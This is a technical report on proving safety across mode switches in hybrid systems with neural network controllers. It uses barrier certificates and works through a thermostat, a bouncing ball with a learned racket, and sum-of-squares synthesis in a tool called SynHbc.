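# Verifying safety across mode switches in hybrid systems with learned controllers

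## How hybrid systems are modelled and what a safety proof must show

A hybrid system is one whose state changes continuously most of the time and instantaneously at certain moments. A walking robot's leg swings smoothly until the foot strikes the ground, which changes the joint velocities at once. A small power grid runs under one control law until a supervisor switches it to another. The continuous change is called flow, and the instantaneous change is called a jump. The system has finitely many discrete conditions, called modes (or "locations" in many papers), each with its own differential equation.

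Verifying the safety of such a system means proving that it can never reach a state its designers have marked as unsafe, such as a fall or a collision. Testing cannot prove this because the continuous state can take infinitely many values, so no set of simulations can cover every behaviour, and those it misses may be unsafe (Prajna, 2005, *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*). A neural network controller adds to the problem because training fits its parameters on a finite sample of states and guarantees nothing about the states in between.

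A hybrid system can be unsafe even if it is safe within every mode, because a jump can carry a safe state to an unsafe one. A proof therefore has to follow the state across each jump as well as along each flow, using the commands the network actually outputs.

### A thermostat as a hybrid automaton

A thermostat is one of the simplest hybrid systems. Let x be the room temperature in degrees Celsius, with time measured in hours. The room cools towards 10 degrees when the heater is off and warms towards 30 degrees when it is on.

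| Mode | Flow | Flow may continue while | Jump may occur when | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | dx/dt = −0.1(x − 10) | x ≥ 18 | 18 ≤ x ≤ 19 | On |
| On | dx/dt = −0.1(x − 30) | x ≤ 22 | 21 ≤ x ≤ 22 | Off |

The room starts in the off mode at between 19 and 21 degrees. Temperatures of 17 or below and of 23 or above are unsafe in both modes. A jump changes the mode but not the temperature.

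This table is already a hybrid automaton, the form that computer scientists mostly use. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, in *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance*, give a typical definition. In slightly simplified notation, a hybrid automaton has these parts:

- a finite set of modes q;
- for each mode, a vector field f(q, x), which gives the rate of change of the continuous state x;
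- for each mode, a mode invariant Inv(q), the set of continuous states in which the system may remain in that mode;
- a set of transitions, each an ordered pair (q, q′) of modes;
- for each transition, a guard Guard(q, q′), the set of continuous states from which the system can take it;
- for each transition, a reset map R(q, q′, x), which gives the continuous state just after the jump;
- a set of initial states.

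Prajna combines the transitions, guards and resets into a single relation, a set of pairs of states between which the system can jump. His reset may also be set-valued, so that one state before the jump can lead to several possible states after it. This is useful when the outcome of an impact is uncertain.

### The flow-set and jump-set form

Control theorists often prefer a more compact notation, (C, F, D, G). *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) and *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions* (Maghenem and Sanfelice, 2019) both use it. The whole state is one vector z. When z is in the flow set C, it may flow according to dz/dt = F(z), and when z is in the jump set D, it may jump to G(z). In the more general version, F and G are set-valued to cover uncertainty about what happens next.

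To translate an automaton into this form, one stores the mode inside the state, z = (q, x), and then sets:

- C = all (q, x) with x in Inv(q);
- F(q, x) = (0, f(q, x)), so that the mode stays constant during flow;
- D = all (q, x) with x in Guard(q, q′) for at least one q′;
- G(q, x) = the set of all (q′, R(q, q′, x)) for which x lies in Guard(q, q′).

For the thermostat, C consists of the pairs (off, x) with x ≥ 18 and the pairs (on, x) with x ≤ 22, and G sends (off, 18.7) to (on, 18.7).

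The translation back uses a single mode with invariant C and vector field F, and one transition from that mode to itself with guard D and reset G. Prajna's definition doesn't allow this transition because it defines guards only between two different modes. It therefore excludes systems that jump back into their own mode, as a bouncing ball does at every impact. The definition of Zhao and colleagues has no such restriction. The four objects also don't include initial states, so one has to specify them separately.

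### Hybrid time

At the moment of a jump, the system has two states, one before and one after, so elapsed time alone is not enough to index a solution. Hybrid time therefore uses a pair (t, j), where t is the elapsed time and j is the number of jumps so far.

Suppose the thermostat starts at 20 degrees with the heater off and always switches as soon as it can. The room cools to 19 degrees after 1.05 hours. The state is (off, 19) at hybrid time (1.05, 0) and (on, 19) at (1.05, 1). The heater then takes another 2.01 hours to bring the room to 21 degrees. The solution is therefore defined on the interval from 0 to 1.05 with j = 0, from 1.05 to 3.06 with j = 1, and so on. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) defines a hybrid time domain as a union of such intervals, with jump times that never decrease. Two successive jump times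 may coincide, so the system can jump twice without flowing in between.

A solution is a function on such a domain that stays in C and obeys F while it flows, and that jumps only from D, to a value allowed by G. A solution need not last for ever. It may reach a state from which it can neither flow nor jump, or it may, like the ideal bouncing ball, make infinitely many jumps before some finite time. Maghenem and Sanfelice call a set forward pre-invariant if no solution that starts in it ever leaves it, and forward invariant if, in addition, every such solution, extended as far as possible, has an unbounded time domain. Safety requires only forward pre-invariance, so a model that can neither flow nor jump from the start counts as safe, although that result is useless. Jirwankar and colleagues therefore add separate conditions under which solutions exist and continue.

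### Forced and permitted jumps

When the heater is off and the room is at 18.7 degrees, the thermostat may switch the heater on or let the room keep cooling, so the jump is optional. At exactly 18 degrees, further cooling would violate the mode invariant, so the jump is forced. In the (C, F, D, G) form, a jump is optional at a state in both C and D from which flow can continue within C, and forced at a state in D from which no flow within C is possible.

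In Prajna's model, every transition may or may not occur, and none is assigned a probability. A safety proof must therefore cover every permitted transition, including those that a properly working device would rarely make.

Suppose the thermostat is modified so that a damper opens whenever the heater starts and lets in a burst of cold air. The room loses 1.5 degrees so fast that the model treats the loss as part of the jump, and the reset from off to on becomes x ↦ x − 1.5. If the thermostat switches at 19 degrees, the room drops to 17.5 and begins to warm. If it switches at 18.4, which the guard also permits, the room drops to 16.9, which is unsafe. A simulator that always jumps as soon as the guard allows would run for years without showing this failure.

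If a thermostat switches promptly and the late jump never happens, its model should have a guard that contains only x = 19 and an off mode that ends there. The proof then assumes that the real device has no sensing delay, and someone has to check that assumption on the device. A model that allows more jumps than the device can make may be impossible to certify, but a proof for it also covers the device.

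### Where a learned controller enters

A network can act on a hybrid system in four places, and its place determines which part of the safety proof must cover it.

The most familiar place for a learned controller is the input during flow. A network π takes the temperature as input and sets the heater's power, so the vector field becomes f(q, x, π(x)). *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) covers this case for systems without jumps. Prajna's theorem for hybrid systems assumes continuous vector fields, and the usual feedforward networks with a continuous output keep the vector field continuous.

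A controller can also act at the instant of the jump. Lindemann and colleagues use separate control laws for flows and jumps, and the jump law directly affects the state after the jump. Jirwankar and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that strikes a wall. The control input is a force while the pendulum swings and, at impact, the coefficient of restitution, which is the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed. In the thermostat, a network that sets how far the damper opens would be a controller of this kind.

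In other systems, the network selects the mode. If it outputs "on" or "off" directly, the guard from off to on is the set of temperatures at which its output is "on". The edge of the guard is then a decision boundary of the network, and the verifier must find or enclose that boundary before it can check the jump. Mode selection can also be used to contain a network. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues describe a switching logic that samples the plant at each time step and switches from an unverified controller to a provably safe one when a safety violation is imminent.

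Digital controllers introduce jumps even where the plant has none. A computer reads the plant state x every T seconds, computes a command and holds it until the next reading. To model this, we add the held command u and a timer s to the state. During flow, u stays constant and s grows at rate 1. When s reaches T, the system jumps, and the reset map sends (x, u, s) to (x, π(x), 0). The jump changes the command but not x, and until the next jump the system runs on a command based on a reading up to T seconds old. If the barrier B depends on x alone, the jump condition holds trivially at the sampling times, but the proof must show that B does not rise through zero during flow under any held command in the model, however old. A barrier that also depends on u and s can be less demanding, but it has two more dimensions.

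### The four barrier conditions

A hybrid system is safe if no solution that starts in an initial state ever reaches an unsafe state. The standard way to prove this without solving the differential equations is a barrier certificate. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) extended the idea to hybrid systems from its earlier use in testing whether nonlinear models fit their data. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) is the journal account, and it adds a version for stochastic systems that bounds the probability of reaching the unsafe set. Prajna's thesis mentions an early application to a NASA life support system with six modes and ten continuous variables.

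The certificate consists of one differentiable function of x for each mode, written here as B(q, x). The functions must satisfy four conditions.

- Initial condition: B(q, x) ≤ 0 for every initial state (q, x).
- Unsafe condition: B(q, x) > 0 for every unsafe state (q, x).
- Flow condition: for every x in Inv(q) with B(q, x) = 0, the derivative of B along the flow, ∇B(q, x) · f(q, x), is strictly negative.
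- Jump condition: if x is in Guard(q, q′) and B(q, x) ≤ 0, then B(q′, R(q, q′, x)) ≤ 0.

The states with B(q, x) ≤ 0 form the certified set of mode q. The jump condition requires every jump from the old mode's certified set to land in the new mode's certified set. If the reset is set-valued, this must hold for every possible landing state. The flow condition must hold for every possible value of any disturbance acting on the flow.

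Half of the literature uses the opposite sign convention. Zhao et al. and Lindemann et al. both require their function to be non-negative on the safe side. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention to the other, and the rest of this report uses B ≤ 0 for certified states.

For the original thermostat, without the damper, the function B(q, x) = (x − 20)² − 6.25 works in both modes. It is at most 0 from 17.5 to 22.5 degrees. It is −5.25 or less on the initial states and 2.75 or more on the unsafe states. In the off mode, the only boundary point inside the mode invariant is 22.5 degrees, where the room is cooling and B falls at a rate of 6.25 per hour. In the on mode, it is 17.5 degrees, where the room is warming and B falls at the same rate. The jumps do not change x, and B is the same function in both modes, so the jump condition holds.

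The functions generally differ from mode to mode, which is useful because each has to satisfy the flow condition only within its own mode invariant and for a single vector field. For example, the temperature of a room at 17.6 degrees changes differently with the heater on than with it off.

The flow condition uses a strict inequality because the non-strict version is too weak. Prajna and Jadbabaie required only that the derivative be at most 0 where B = 0. Suppose dx/dt = 1 and B(x) = x³, with the start at x = −1 and the unsafe states at x ≥ 1. B vanishes only at x = 0, where its derivative along the flow is 3x² = 0, so the weaker condition holds. But the state passes through 0 and becomes unsafe two time units after the start. Prajna's thesis and *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* use the strict inequality. Maghenem and Sanfelice instead impose a non-strict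 inequality on a neighbourhood just outside the certified set, and check the boundary alone only where the gradient of B and the flow are regular enough.

Conditions stricter than necessary can make a certificate easier to compute. Prajna gives a version in which the derivative of B is at most 0 throughout the mode invariant, and B(q′, R(q, q′, x)) ≤ λB(q, x) on the whole guard for some fixed λ ≥ 0. The second inequality implies the jump condition, since its right-hand side is at most 0 whenever B(q, x) is. Setting λ = 0 requires every jump to land in the certified set, even from an uncertified state, while setting λ = 1 forbids any jump from raising B. Certificates of this kind form a convex set, which makes them far easier to search for by optimisation, but fewer functions qualify. The thermostat's function does not, because at 19 degrees with the heater off, B is −5.25 and rising.

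The conditions are the same whether an engineer guesses B, an optimiser computes it, or a neural network learns it from data. They must hold at every state they cover, so checking a network only at its training points does not prove them. The hybrid control barrier functions of Lindemann and colleagues guarantee that at each relevant state, some admissible input keeps the system in the certified set, but not that a learned controller will output such an input. A proof about a particular controller network must therefore show that the conditions hold when the input is that network's output.

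### Why the conditions are enough

The proof is by induction on the number of jumps. The claim is that, for any solution that starts in an initial state, B is at most 0 throughout every interval j that the solution reaches.

At the start of interval 0 the claim holds by the initial condition.

Suppose B is at most 0 at the start of an interval but becomes positive at some later time t during the flow. Because B changes continuously along the flow, there is a last time s before t at which B is at most 0, and B is exactly 0 at s. The flow condition makes the derivative of B strictly negative at s, so B is below 0 immediately afterwards. This contradicts the choice of s as the last such time before t. B therefore stays at most 0 to the end of the interval.

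If the interval ends in a jump, the state just before the jump lies in a guard and has B ≤ 0. By the jump condition, the state just after it has B ≤ 0 in the new mode, so the flow argument applies again to the next interval. Since unsafe states have B > 0, the solution never reaches one. This argument holds for both forced and permitted jumps, and for intervals of zero length.

Without the jump condition, the proof fails at the transition from one interval to the next. The flow argument still works within each interval, but it assumes that B is at most 0 when the interval begins. The initial condition establishes this for interval 0, but only the jump condition establishes it for later intervals.

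The thermostat with the damper fails at this step. Its initial, unsafe and flow conditions are the same as the ordinary thermostat's, since none of them involves the reset, and the function above satisfies all three. But a jump from 18.4 degrees, where B is −3.69, lands at 16.9 degrees, where B is 3.36. No other choice of B would work, because the room can actually reach 16.9 degrees. It cools from 20 to 18.4 degrees in about an hour and three quarters, and then the heater starts, causing the jump.

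Suppose now that a network sets the damper. To preserve this B, the temperature drop it causes at the jump must be at most x − 17.5 degrees for every x between 18 and 19. That allows a drop of 1.5 degrees at the top of the guard but only 0.5 degrees at the bottom. To verify a learned controller at a jump, a verifier has to prove this kind of inequality on the network's output for every input in a region, and good average performance in training does not prove it.

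The conditions are sufficient for safety, but failing to meet them does not show that a system is unsafe. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* (2013) notes that a system may still be safe when a search for polynomial barriers finds none. Prajna proves a partial converse, that a safe continuous system has a barrier certificate under certain technical conditions. His theorem does not extend to systems with jumps, and it does not guarantee that the certificate has a form that existing searches cover. He also notes that safety questions are undecidable even for very simple classes of hybrid systems, so no algorithm can answer all of them. A concrete violation of the jump condition does not prove that the system is unsafe either, because the system may never reach the certified state from which the jump lands outside the next certified set. Proving that the system is unsafe requires a solution that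 starts in an initial state and reaches an unsafe one.

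## A bouncing ball with a learned racket: safe flight, unsafe bounce

A ball bounces straight up and down between a racket at floor level and a ceiling 2 metres above it. At each bounce a neural network reads the ball's speed and sets how hard the racket returns it. Between bounces the network does nothing. The numbers are made up for illustration and are simple enough to check by hand.

Let x be the height in metres and v the velocity in metres per second, positive upwards, with gravity at 10 m/s². The system has one mode, and in the (C, F, D, G) form its parts are:

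- C: all states with x > 0, and those with x = 0 and v ≥ 0;
- F(x, v) = (v, −10);
- D: all states with x = 0 and v < 0;
- G(0, v) = (0, −κv), where the gain κ is the network's output.

A gain below 1 slows the ball, and a gain above 1 speeds it up. States with x > 2 are unsafe. The ball starts at rest at a height of at most 1.8 m.

### Flight

The barrier is B(x, v) = 10x + v²/2 − 20. The first two terms are the ball's potential and kinetic energy per kilogram, and 20 is the energy per kilogram of a ball at rest at the ceiling. B is positive in every unsafe state, because 10x > 20 there, and is at most −2 in every initial state.

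During flight, the derivative of B is 10 · v + v · (−10) = 0, so B is constant. This fails the strict flow condition, which requires a negative derivative wherever B = 0. The strict condition isn't necessary here because the derivative is zero at every state, not only on the boundary, so B stays at or below zero during flight if it starts there. Prajna's convex version of the conditions allows such a flow for the same reason.

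A rising ball peaks when v = 0, at a height of 2 + B/10 metres. Flight from any certified state therefore stays at or below the 2 m ceiling, while a rising ball with B > 0 always goes above it. This would complete the safety proof if the racket never touched the ball.

### The bounce

A ball dropped from 1.8 m reaches the racket at 6 m/s with B = 18 − 20 = −2, which is certified. If the network outputs κ = 1.1, the ball leaves at 6.6 m/s, fast enough to rise to 2.18 m, with B = 21.78 − 20 = +1.78. It hits the ceiling even though both flights satisfy the flow condition.

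No check on derivatives could have caught this. Liu and Ni (2025), in *Safety Control of Impulsive Systems with Control Barrier Functions and Adaptive Gains*, make the point for systems with sudden impulses: a derivative cannot capture an instantaneous change, so one has to evaluate the barrier at the state just after it. For the ball, that means putting the network inside the reset map and the reset map inside B. If the ball arrives at speed s, so that v = −s, the result is

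B(G(0, −s)) = κ(s)²s²/2 − 20.

The arriving ball is certified when s²/2 ≤ 20, that is, when s ≤ √40 ≈ 6.325. The jump condition requires the expression above to be at most 0 for all those speeds, which simplifies to

κ(s) · s ≤ √40 for every s from 0 to √40.

No certified ball may leave the racket faster than 6.325 m/s. A faster ball will rise above 2 m, so a violation at a speed the ball can reach is a real collision, not just a gap in the proof.

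The restriction to certified speeds matters because a racket with any positive minimum gain cannot meet a jump condition that covers all speeds. If the gain cannot go below 0.5, for example, the racket returns a 13 m/s ball at 6.5 m/s or more, which is too fast to meet the condition. But a ball arriving at 13 m/s already has B = 64.5, so no certified flight can produce it. Prajna's convex version constrains the whole guard, so such a racket cannot meet it with λ = 0, and a larger λ limits the gain for very fast balls to about √λ.

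### Bounding the network's output

Suppose that retraining yields a network with a single hidden unit:

κ(s) = 1.05 − 0.07 · max(0, s − 5).

The gain is 1.05 for balls arriving at up to 5 m/s and falls by 0.07 for each further metre per second. Balls arriving below 5.71 m/s gain speed and faster ones lose it, so the bounces settle at that speed, where the gain is 1 and the ball rises to 1.63 m.

With one hidden unit, a reader can find the worst case directly. The return speed κ(s) · s grows with s over the certified range, so its maximum is at s = √40 ≈ 6.325, where it is 6.05 m/s, well below the limit. With thousands of units, the maximum is too hard to find by hand, so a verifier computes an upper bound on it. The simplest method passes a range of inputs through the network. If s lies between 0 and 6.325, then s − 5 lies between −5 and 1.325, the hidden unit between 0 and 1.325, and κ between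 0.957 and 1.05. The verifier then multiplies the highest gain in the range by the highest speed.

| Arrival speed (m/s) | Bound on κ | Bound on return speed (m/s) | Bound on B after the bounce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6.325 | 1.05 | 6.64 | +2.05 | fails |
| 0 to 6 | 1.05 | 6.30 | −0.16 | passes |
| 6 to 6.325 | 0.98 | 6.20 | −0.79 | passes |

The check over the full range fails even though the network is safe, because it pairs the gain of 1.05, which the network outputs only for slow balls, with the speed of the fastest ball. Splitting the range at 6 m/s puts that gain and that speed in separate checks, and both checks pass. Together they cover every certified speed, so the jump condition holds and the ball never passes 2 m.

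A single cut works only if it falls between about 5.72 and 6.02 m/s. Without this interval, a verifier can cut every failing range in half and try again. Here that takes four cuts, leaves five ranges, and gives a worst return speed of 6.23 m/s.

With tighter bounds, a verifier needs to split the speed range fewer times. Linear bound propagation encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input, where the method above uses two constants. One valid linear bound for the racket is κ(s) ≤ 1.4 − 0.07s. It is exact above 5 m/s and far too high for slow balls, where that does no harm. It proves the jump condition over the whole range without splitting, since (1.4 − 0.07s) · s reaches only 6.05 at the top speed. However, the constant 1.05 is also a valid linear bound, and a verifier that picks it still has to split the range.

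Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use bounds of this kind for systems without jumps whose barrier is a network. They divide the state space into small regions and refine those where the bounds are too loose. Their flow condition contains the barrier's gradient, so they had to extend the method from a network's values to its derivatives and bound the products of derivatives that the chain rule creates. A jump condition compares only values of B, so it doesn't require these extensions. Ordinary bounds on the controller's output are enough when B is a formula. When B is also a network, the bounds pass through both networks in turn.

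The ball's jump condition has only one variable, so the number of ranges stays small. A robot's state just before impact has many variables, and halving a region along each of n axes produces 2ⁿ pieces.

### When the real bounce is stronger than the model

The proof assumes that the engineer's reset map is accurate. Suppose the racket returns every ball 1% faster than the map predicts. The bound for the lower range then rises from 6.30 to 6.36 m/s, above the limit of 6.325 m/s, and the bound on B rises to +0.24. The two-range proof no longer holds, because it tolerates an error of only 0.4% in the return speed.

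The ball is still safe, because its true worst return rises only from 6.05 to 6.11 m/s. The network could tolerate a bounce up to 4.5% stronger than modelled. The proof with five ranges also holds under the 1% error, with a bound of 6.29 m/s, so the finer bounds that make the proof possible also give it some tolerance to modelling errors.

Someone who runs the verifier on the wrong reset map won't see any of this, because the computation succeeds and the proof is correct for the modeled ball, which differs from the real one. Making the reset set-valued fixes this by including the error in the model, so that the ball may leave at any speed within 1% of κ(s) · s. The jump condition then tightens to κ(s) · s ≤ √40/1.01 ≈ 6.26. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) builds such allowances into the learning problem, with one robust constraint for flows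 and another for jumps. Someone still has to measure real bounces to find out whether 1% is enough.

Errors in the speed reading change the gain the network chooses. If the sensor reads a 6.325 m/s ball as 5 m/s, the racket applies a gain of 1.05 and returns the ball at 6.64 m/s. This network can tolerate a reading up to 0.61 m/s too low.

### Two published balls

Lindemann and colleagues also use a controlled bouncing ball to illustrate their definitions. The ball has one input during flight, which they compare to controllable wind resistance, and another at the bounce, which they compare to controllable floor damping. Their safe set limits speed but not height. With the sign reversed to match the convention here, their barrier is B = v² − ζ for some constant ζ. A bounce with gain κ must satisfy (κv)² ≤ ζ, which for ζ = 40 is the inequality derived above.

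Here, though, the flight is harder to keep safe than the bounce. A falling ball speeds up, so this B rises during flight unless the controller intervenes, and at the speed limit the flight input has to cancel gravity completely. At the bounce, Lindemann and colleagues allow any real number as the gain, so a suitable one always exists, since zero always works. But that doesn't guarantee that a learned controller will choose a suitable gain, since one also existed when the racket's network output 1.1.

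*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned player that must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it in the air. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses whether to hit. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 m up, and it sends the ball down at 4 m/s or faster. The ball then keeps a random 85% to 97% of its speed when it bounces off the floor, which the player cannot control. The system is unsafe if the ball can die, meaning that it is within a centimetre of the floor and moving at 1 m/s or less. Training used a penalty of 1,000 points for a dead ball and 1 point for a hit, but the learned strategy was still unsafe.

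The authors therefore computed a shield, which removes any action that could lead to a dead ball from the player's choices. This requires dividing the state space into cells and determining which cells the ball can reach from each cell, including by bouncing. They compared two ways of doing so.

JuliaReach, a tool that computes an enclosure of all the states reachable from a cell, produced a shield that is safe by construction. The computation took 41 hours with 3.6 million cells and a time step of 0.001. With a time step twice as long, it classified the starting state as unsafe, and with a quarter as many cells, it could not prove that any safe strategy existed. The system was the same in each case, so these failures came from enclosures that were too loose, as with the racket's single bound.

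Simulating sample points from each cell, four per dimension, was much faster and took 19 minutes at the same resolution. A player choosing at random then completed a million episodes under this shield without a dead ball, which gave a 99% confidence interval of 99.9999% to 100% for the probability of safety. But samples can miss a transition, so the result is statistical evidence and not a proof. Testing did find an unsafe run with coarser cells and two points per dimension.

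*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates the sampling method and applies it to the same ball. One version also treats leaving the modelled range of heights and speeds as unsafe. The resulting shield forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast, much as it would if there were a ceiling.

### Infinitely many bounces

If a constant gain of 0.5 replaces the network and the ball is again dropped from 1.8 m, it reaches the racket after 0.6 seconds. The next flight also lasts 0.6 seconds, the one after that 0.3, then 0.15, and so on. These times, including the initial fall, add up to 1.8 seconds, so the ball bounces infinitely many times in a finite time, which is called Zeno behaviour. For any constant gain κ below 1 and first arrival speed s, the flights after the first impact last 2κs/(10(1 − κ)) seconds in total.

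Moeller and Ames (2026), in *Hybrid Systems as Coalgebras*, bound this time without summing the flights. For a ball with constant gain κ, their function is the time until the next impact plus 2/(g(1 − κ)) times the speed at that impact, where g is gravity. The function falls at a rate of 1 during flight and never rises at a bounce, so the total flight time cannot exceed the function's starting value. For the ball above, this gives a bound of 3.0 seconds, which is correct but loose. The argument has the same two parts as a barrier proof, a condition on flows and a condition on jumps, but they limit time instead of height.

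With a learned gain κ, Zeno behaviour depends on the gain the network produces for very slow balls. If κ stays below some constant less than 1 near zero speed, any ball that becomes slow enough will bounce infinitely often in a finite time. The one-unit network above has a gain of 1.05 there, so its bounces grow and never die out. A controller trained to save effort might well produce Zeno behaviour. Clark and Oprea (2022), in *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems*, study a controlled ball that loses speed at impacts and must reach a given state at a given time. If that time is far enough away, it is better to apply control only near the end, and the ball can go through a Zeno phase before then.

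The barrier proof for a constant gain of 0.5 is sound, and its induction covers the flight after every bounce. But all of these flights end before 1.8 seconds, so the proof covers nothing later. The solution still counts as complete because its hybrid time domain is unbounded in the number of jumps. The theorem of Lindemann and colleagues guarantees an unbounded domain when the certified set is compact, and this solution satisfies that guarantee even though its time never passes 1.8 seconds.

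The gap matters when the model contains more than a single ball, which is harmless at rest on the floor. *Prolongation and stability of Zeno solutions to hybrid dynamical systems* (Dashkovskiy and Feketa, 2015) models two independent balls as one system, dropped from heights of 1 and 3. The lower ball reaches its Zeno time first, and the joint solution ends there while the higher ball is still bouncing. Suppose the higher ball has a faulty racket that would drive it into the ceiling a second later. No solution of the joint model reaches that moment, so the pair is safe by the usual definition. A method that follows solutions forwards in time would miss the fault, but a barrier that includes the higher ball's energy would still expose it, because the jump condition applies to states whether or not a solution reaches them.

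One remedy is to change the model so that the bouncing stops. *A model of systems with modes and mode transitions* (2021) notes that a physical ball effectively comes to rest after finitely many bounces, and that ignoring bounces below some size removes the Zeno behaviour. The racket model can include a rest mode, which the ball enters when it arrives at less than 0.1 m/s. With a gain of 0.5 and a first arrival at 6 m/s, the ball enters this mode at the seventh impact. The jump into rest mode needs its own check, which is easy here because a ball at rest on the floor has B = −20.

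Dashkovskiy and Feketa keep the infinitely many bounces and restart the solution from the point the bounces converge to, with a third index that counts the restarts. The barrier proof still holds at the restart point because B is continuous, so a limit of states with B ≤ 0 also has B ≤ 0. *Signal Sets on Time Scales with Application to Hybrid Systems* (2020) extends the motion past the Zeno time by leaving the ball at rest, and warns that such an extension may not be a solution of the original system. In the model used here it is not a solution, because the flow map still accelerates a ball at rest on the floor downwards at 10 m/s². Any proof about the time after 1.8 seconds therefore depends on an extra rule that the modeller has to choose, and the flow and jump conditions have to hold for that rule too.

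## Two-mode polynomial systems: learning a barrier for each mode

The bouncing ball's energy served as a ready-made barrier. Most systems don't have one, and a system with several modes needs a barrier function for each mode, chosen so that every jump lands in a certified set. SynHbc, a tool by Zhao and colleagues, learns these functions as small neural networks and then checks them with algebra. It accepts hybrid automata in which polynomials describe all the vector fields, resets and sets. These systems contain no learned controller, and adding one takes an extra approximation step.

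SynHbc uses a loop known as counterexample-guided synthesis. A learner fits one candidate B per mode to sampled states, and a verifier tries to prove that the candidates meet the barrier conditions at every state. If the proof fails, the tool looks for states that violate a condition, adds them to the samples and trains again. The learner can make mistakes without making the result unsound, because the tool accepts candidates only after the verifier has proved that they meet the conditions.

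### Jump and flow conditions with multipliers

SynHbc keeps the usual initial and unsafe conditions. It replaces the other two with inequalities that contain multipliers, which are extra polynomials λ and γ. With signs reversed to match the convention here, they are:

- Flow condition: ∇B(q, x) · f(q, x) < λ(q, x) · B(q, x) for every x in Inv(q).
- Jump condition: B(q′, R(q, q′, x)) ≤ γ(x) · B(q, x) for every x in Guard(q, q′), where γ(x) ≥ 0.

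The second inequality is the one in Prajna's convex version, with a polynomial γ in place of his constant. It again implies the original jump condition, because the right-hand side is at most 0 whenever B(q, x) is. As before, γ = 0 requires every jump in the guard to land in the certified set, wherever it starts. With γ = 2, a jump from B = 3 may land where B is as high as 6, but a jump from B = −3 must land where B is −6 or lower. Because γ can vary across the guard, it can be large where the old mode is uncertified and small where the old mode is certified.

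Zhao and colleagues' flow condition guarantees that B falls where B = 0, but not, as they say, wherever B ≤ 0. The multiplier λ may be negative, which makes the right-hand side positive wherever B < 0, so B may rise there. This is useful for the thermostat, whose function failed Prajna's convex version because B rises at 19 degrees with the heater off. It passes this condition with λ = −2, provided that the off mode stops at 23 degrees and the on mode at 17. At 19 degrees B is −5.25, so the condition allows it to rise at up to 10.5 per hour, and it rises at 1.8.

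The theorem is still correct, but it needs a comparison argument. Follow the system along one flow, and let b(t) and l(t) be the values of B and λ at time t. The flow condition says that db/dt < l·b. Now multiply b by the positive factor m(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ l(s) ds). By the product rule,

d(m·b)/dt = m · (db/dt − l·b) < 0.

So m·b decreases throughout the flow. If b starts at or below zero, m·b stays at or below zero, and so does b because m is positive. The induction over jumps then proceeds as before.

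### Sums of squares and linear matrix inequalities

Each condition now requires some polynomial to be non-negative on some set. Deciding this exactly takes a lot of computation in general, but it is sufficient to show that the polynomial equals a sum of squares, which cannot be negative.

Take p(x) = x⁴ − x² + 1. To look for squares, write p as zᵀQz, where z = (1, x, x²) and Q is the symmetric matrix with rows

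- (1, 0, q)
- (0, −1 − 2q, 0)
- (q, 0, 1)

Every value of q gives the same p, because the two corner entries contribute 2q·x² and the middle entry subtracts it. The matrix Q is positive semidefinite if vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, and zᵀQz is then a sum of squares. This holds for q from −1 to −½. Setting q = −1 gives p = (x² − 1)² + x², and q = −½ gives p = (x² − ½)² + ¾.

Finding q means solving a linear matrix inequality, which requires a matrix whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns to be positive semidefinite. The solutions form a convex set, so if two values of q work, every value between them also works. Solvers for semidefinite programs use this convexity and can handle matrices with thousands of entries.

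A barrier condition requires some polynomial p to be non-negative only on a certain set, such as a guard. If the guard is the set where g(x) ≥ 0, it is enough to find sums of squares σ₀ and σ₁ with p = σ₀ + σ₁·g, because the right-hand side is then non-negative wherever g is. Putinar's Positivstellensatz guarantees that such a formula exists for any polynomial that is strictly positive on a suitable bounded set. The theorem gives no useful limit on the degrees of σ₀ and σ₁, but software has to set one. A check can therefore fail because the limit was too low, even if B is a valid barrier.

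For a jump, SynHbc's verifier looks for a sum of squares η and a non-negative γ that make

γ(x) · B_old(x) − B_new(R(x)) − η(x) · g(x)

a sum of squares.

### Why the tool fixes B first

If B and γ are both unknown, the first term multiplies unknown coefficients together, so the constraint is bilinear and its solutions need not form a convex set. For example, the pairs (γ, b) = (2, 0) and (0, 2) both satisfy γ·b ≤ 0, but their midpoint, (1, 1), does not. Bilinear matrix inequalities are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them efficiently. The flow condition has the same problem with λ and B.

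The usual workaround is to choose the multipliers in advance and solve for B, which excludes every barrier that needs different multipliers. In *Safety verification of nonlinear hybrid systems based on bilinear programming*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues instead tackle the problem directly by splitting it into two successive optimisation problems. SynHbc takes B from the learner and solves for the multipliers. With B fixed, the remaining unknowns all appear linearly, so the check is convex. It also splits into separate small problems, one for each condition in each mode or transition, because no two conditions share an unknown.

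The hard part of the search now happens during training, where failing to find a good B does not compromise the proof.

Numerical solvers still round, so a matrix that a solver reports as positive semidefinite may have a slightly negative eigenvalue. *Barrier Certificates Revisited* warns that such errors can make a certificate unsound, and it adds a symbolic check after the solver runs. Zhao and colleagues call SynHbc formally sound, but they list more accurate sum-of-squares checks and proof assistants such as Coq as future work. Rounding is less likely to invalidate a certificate that meets its conditions by a wide margin.

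### Training on four loss terms

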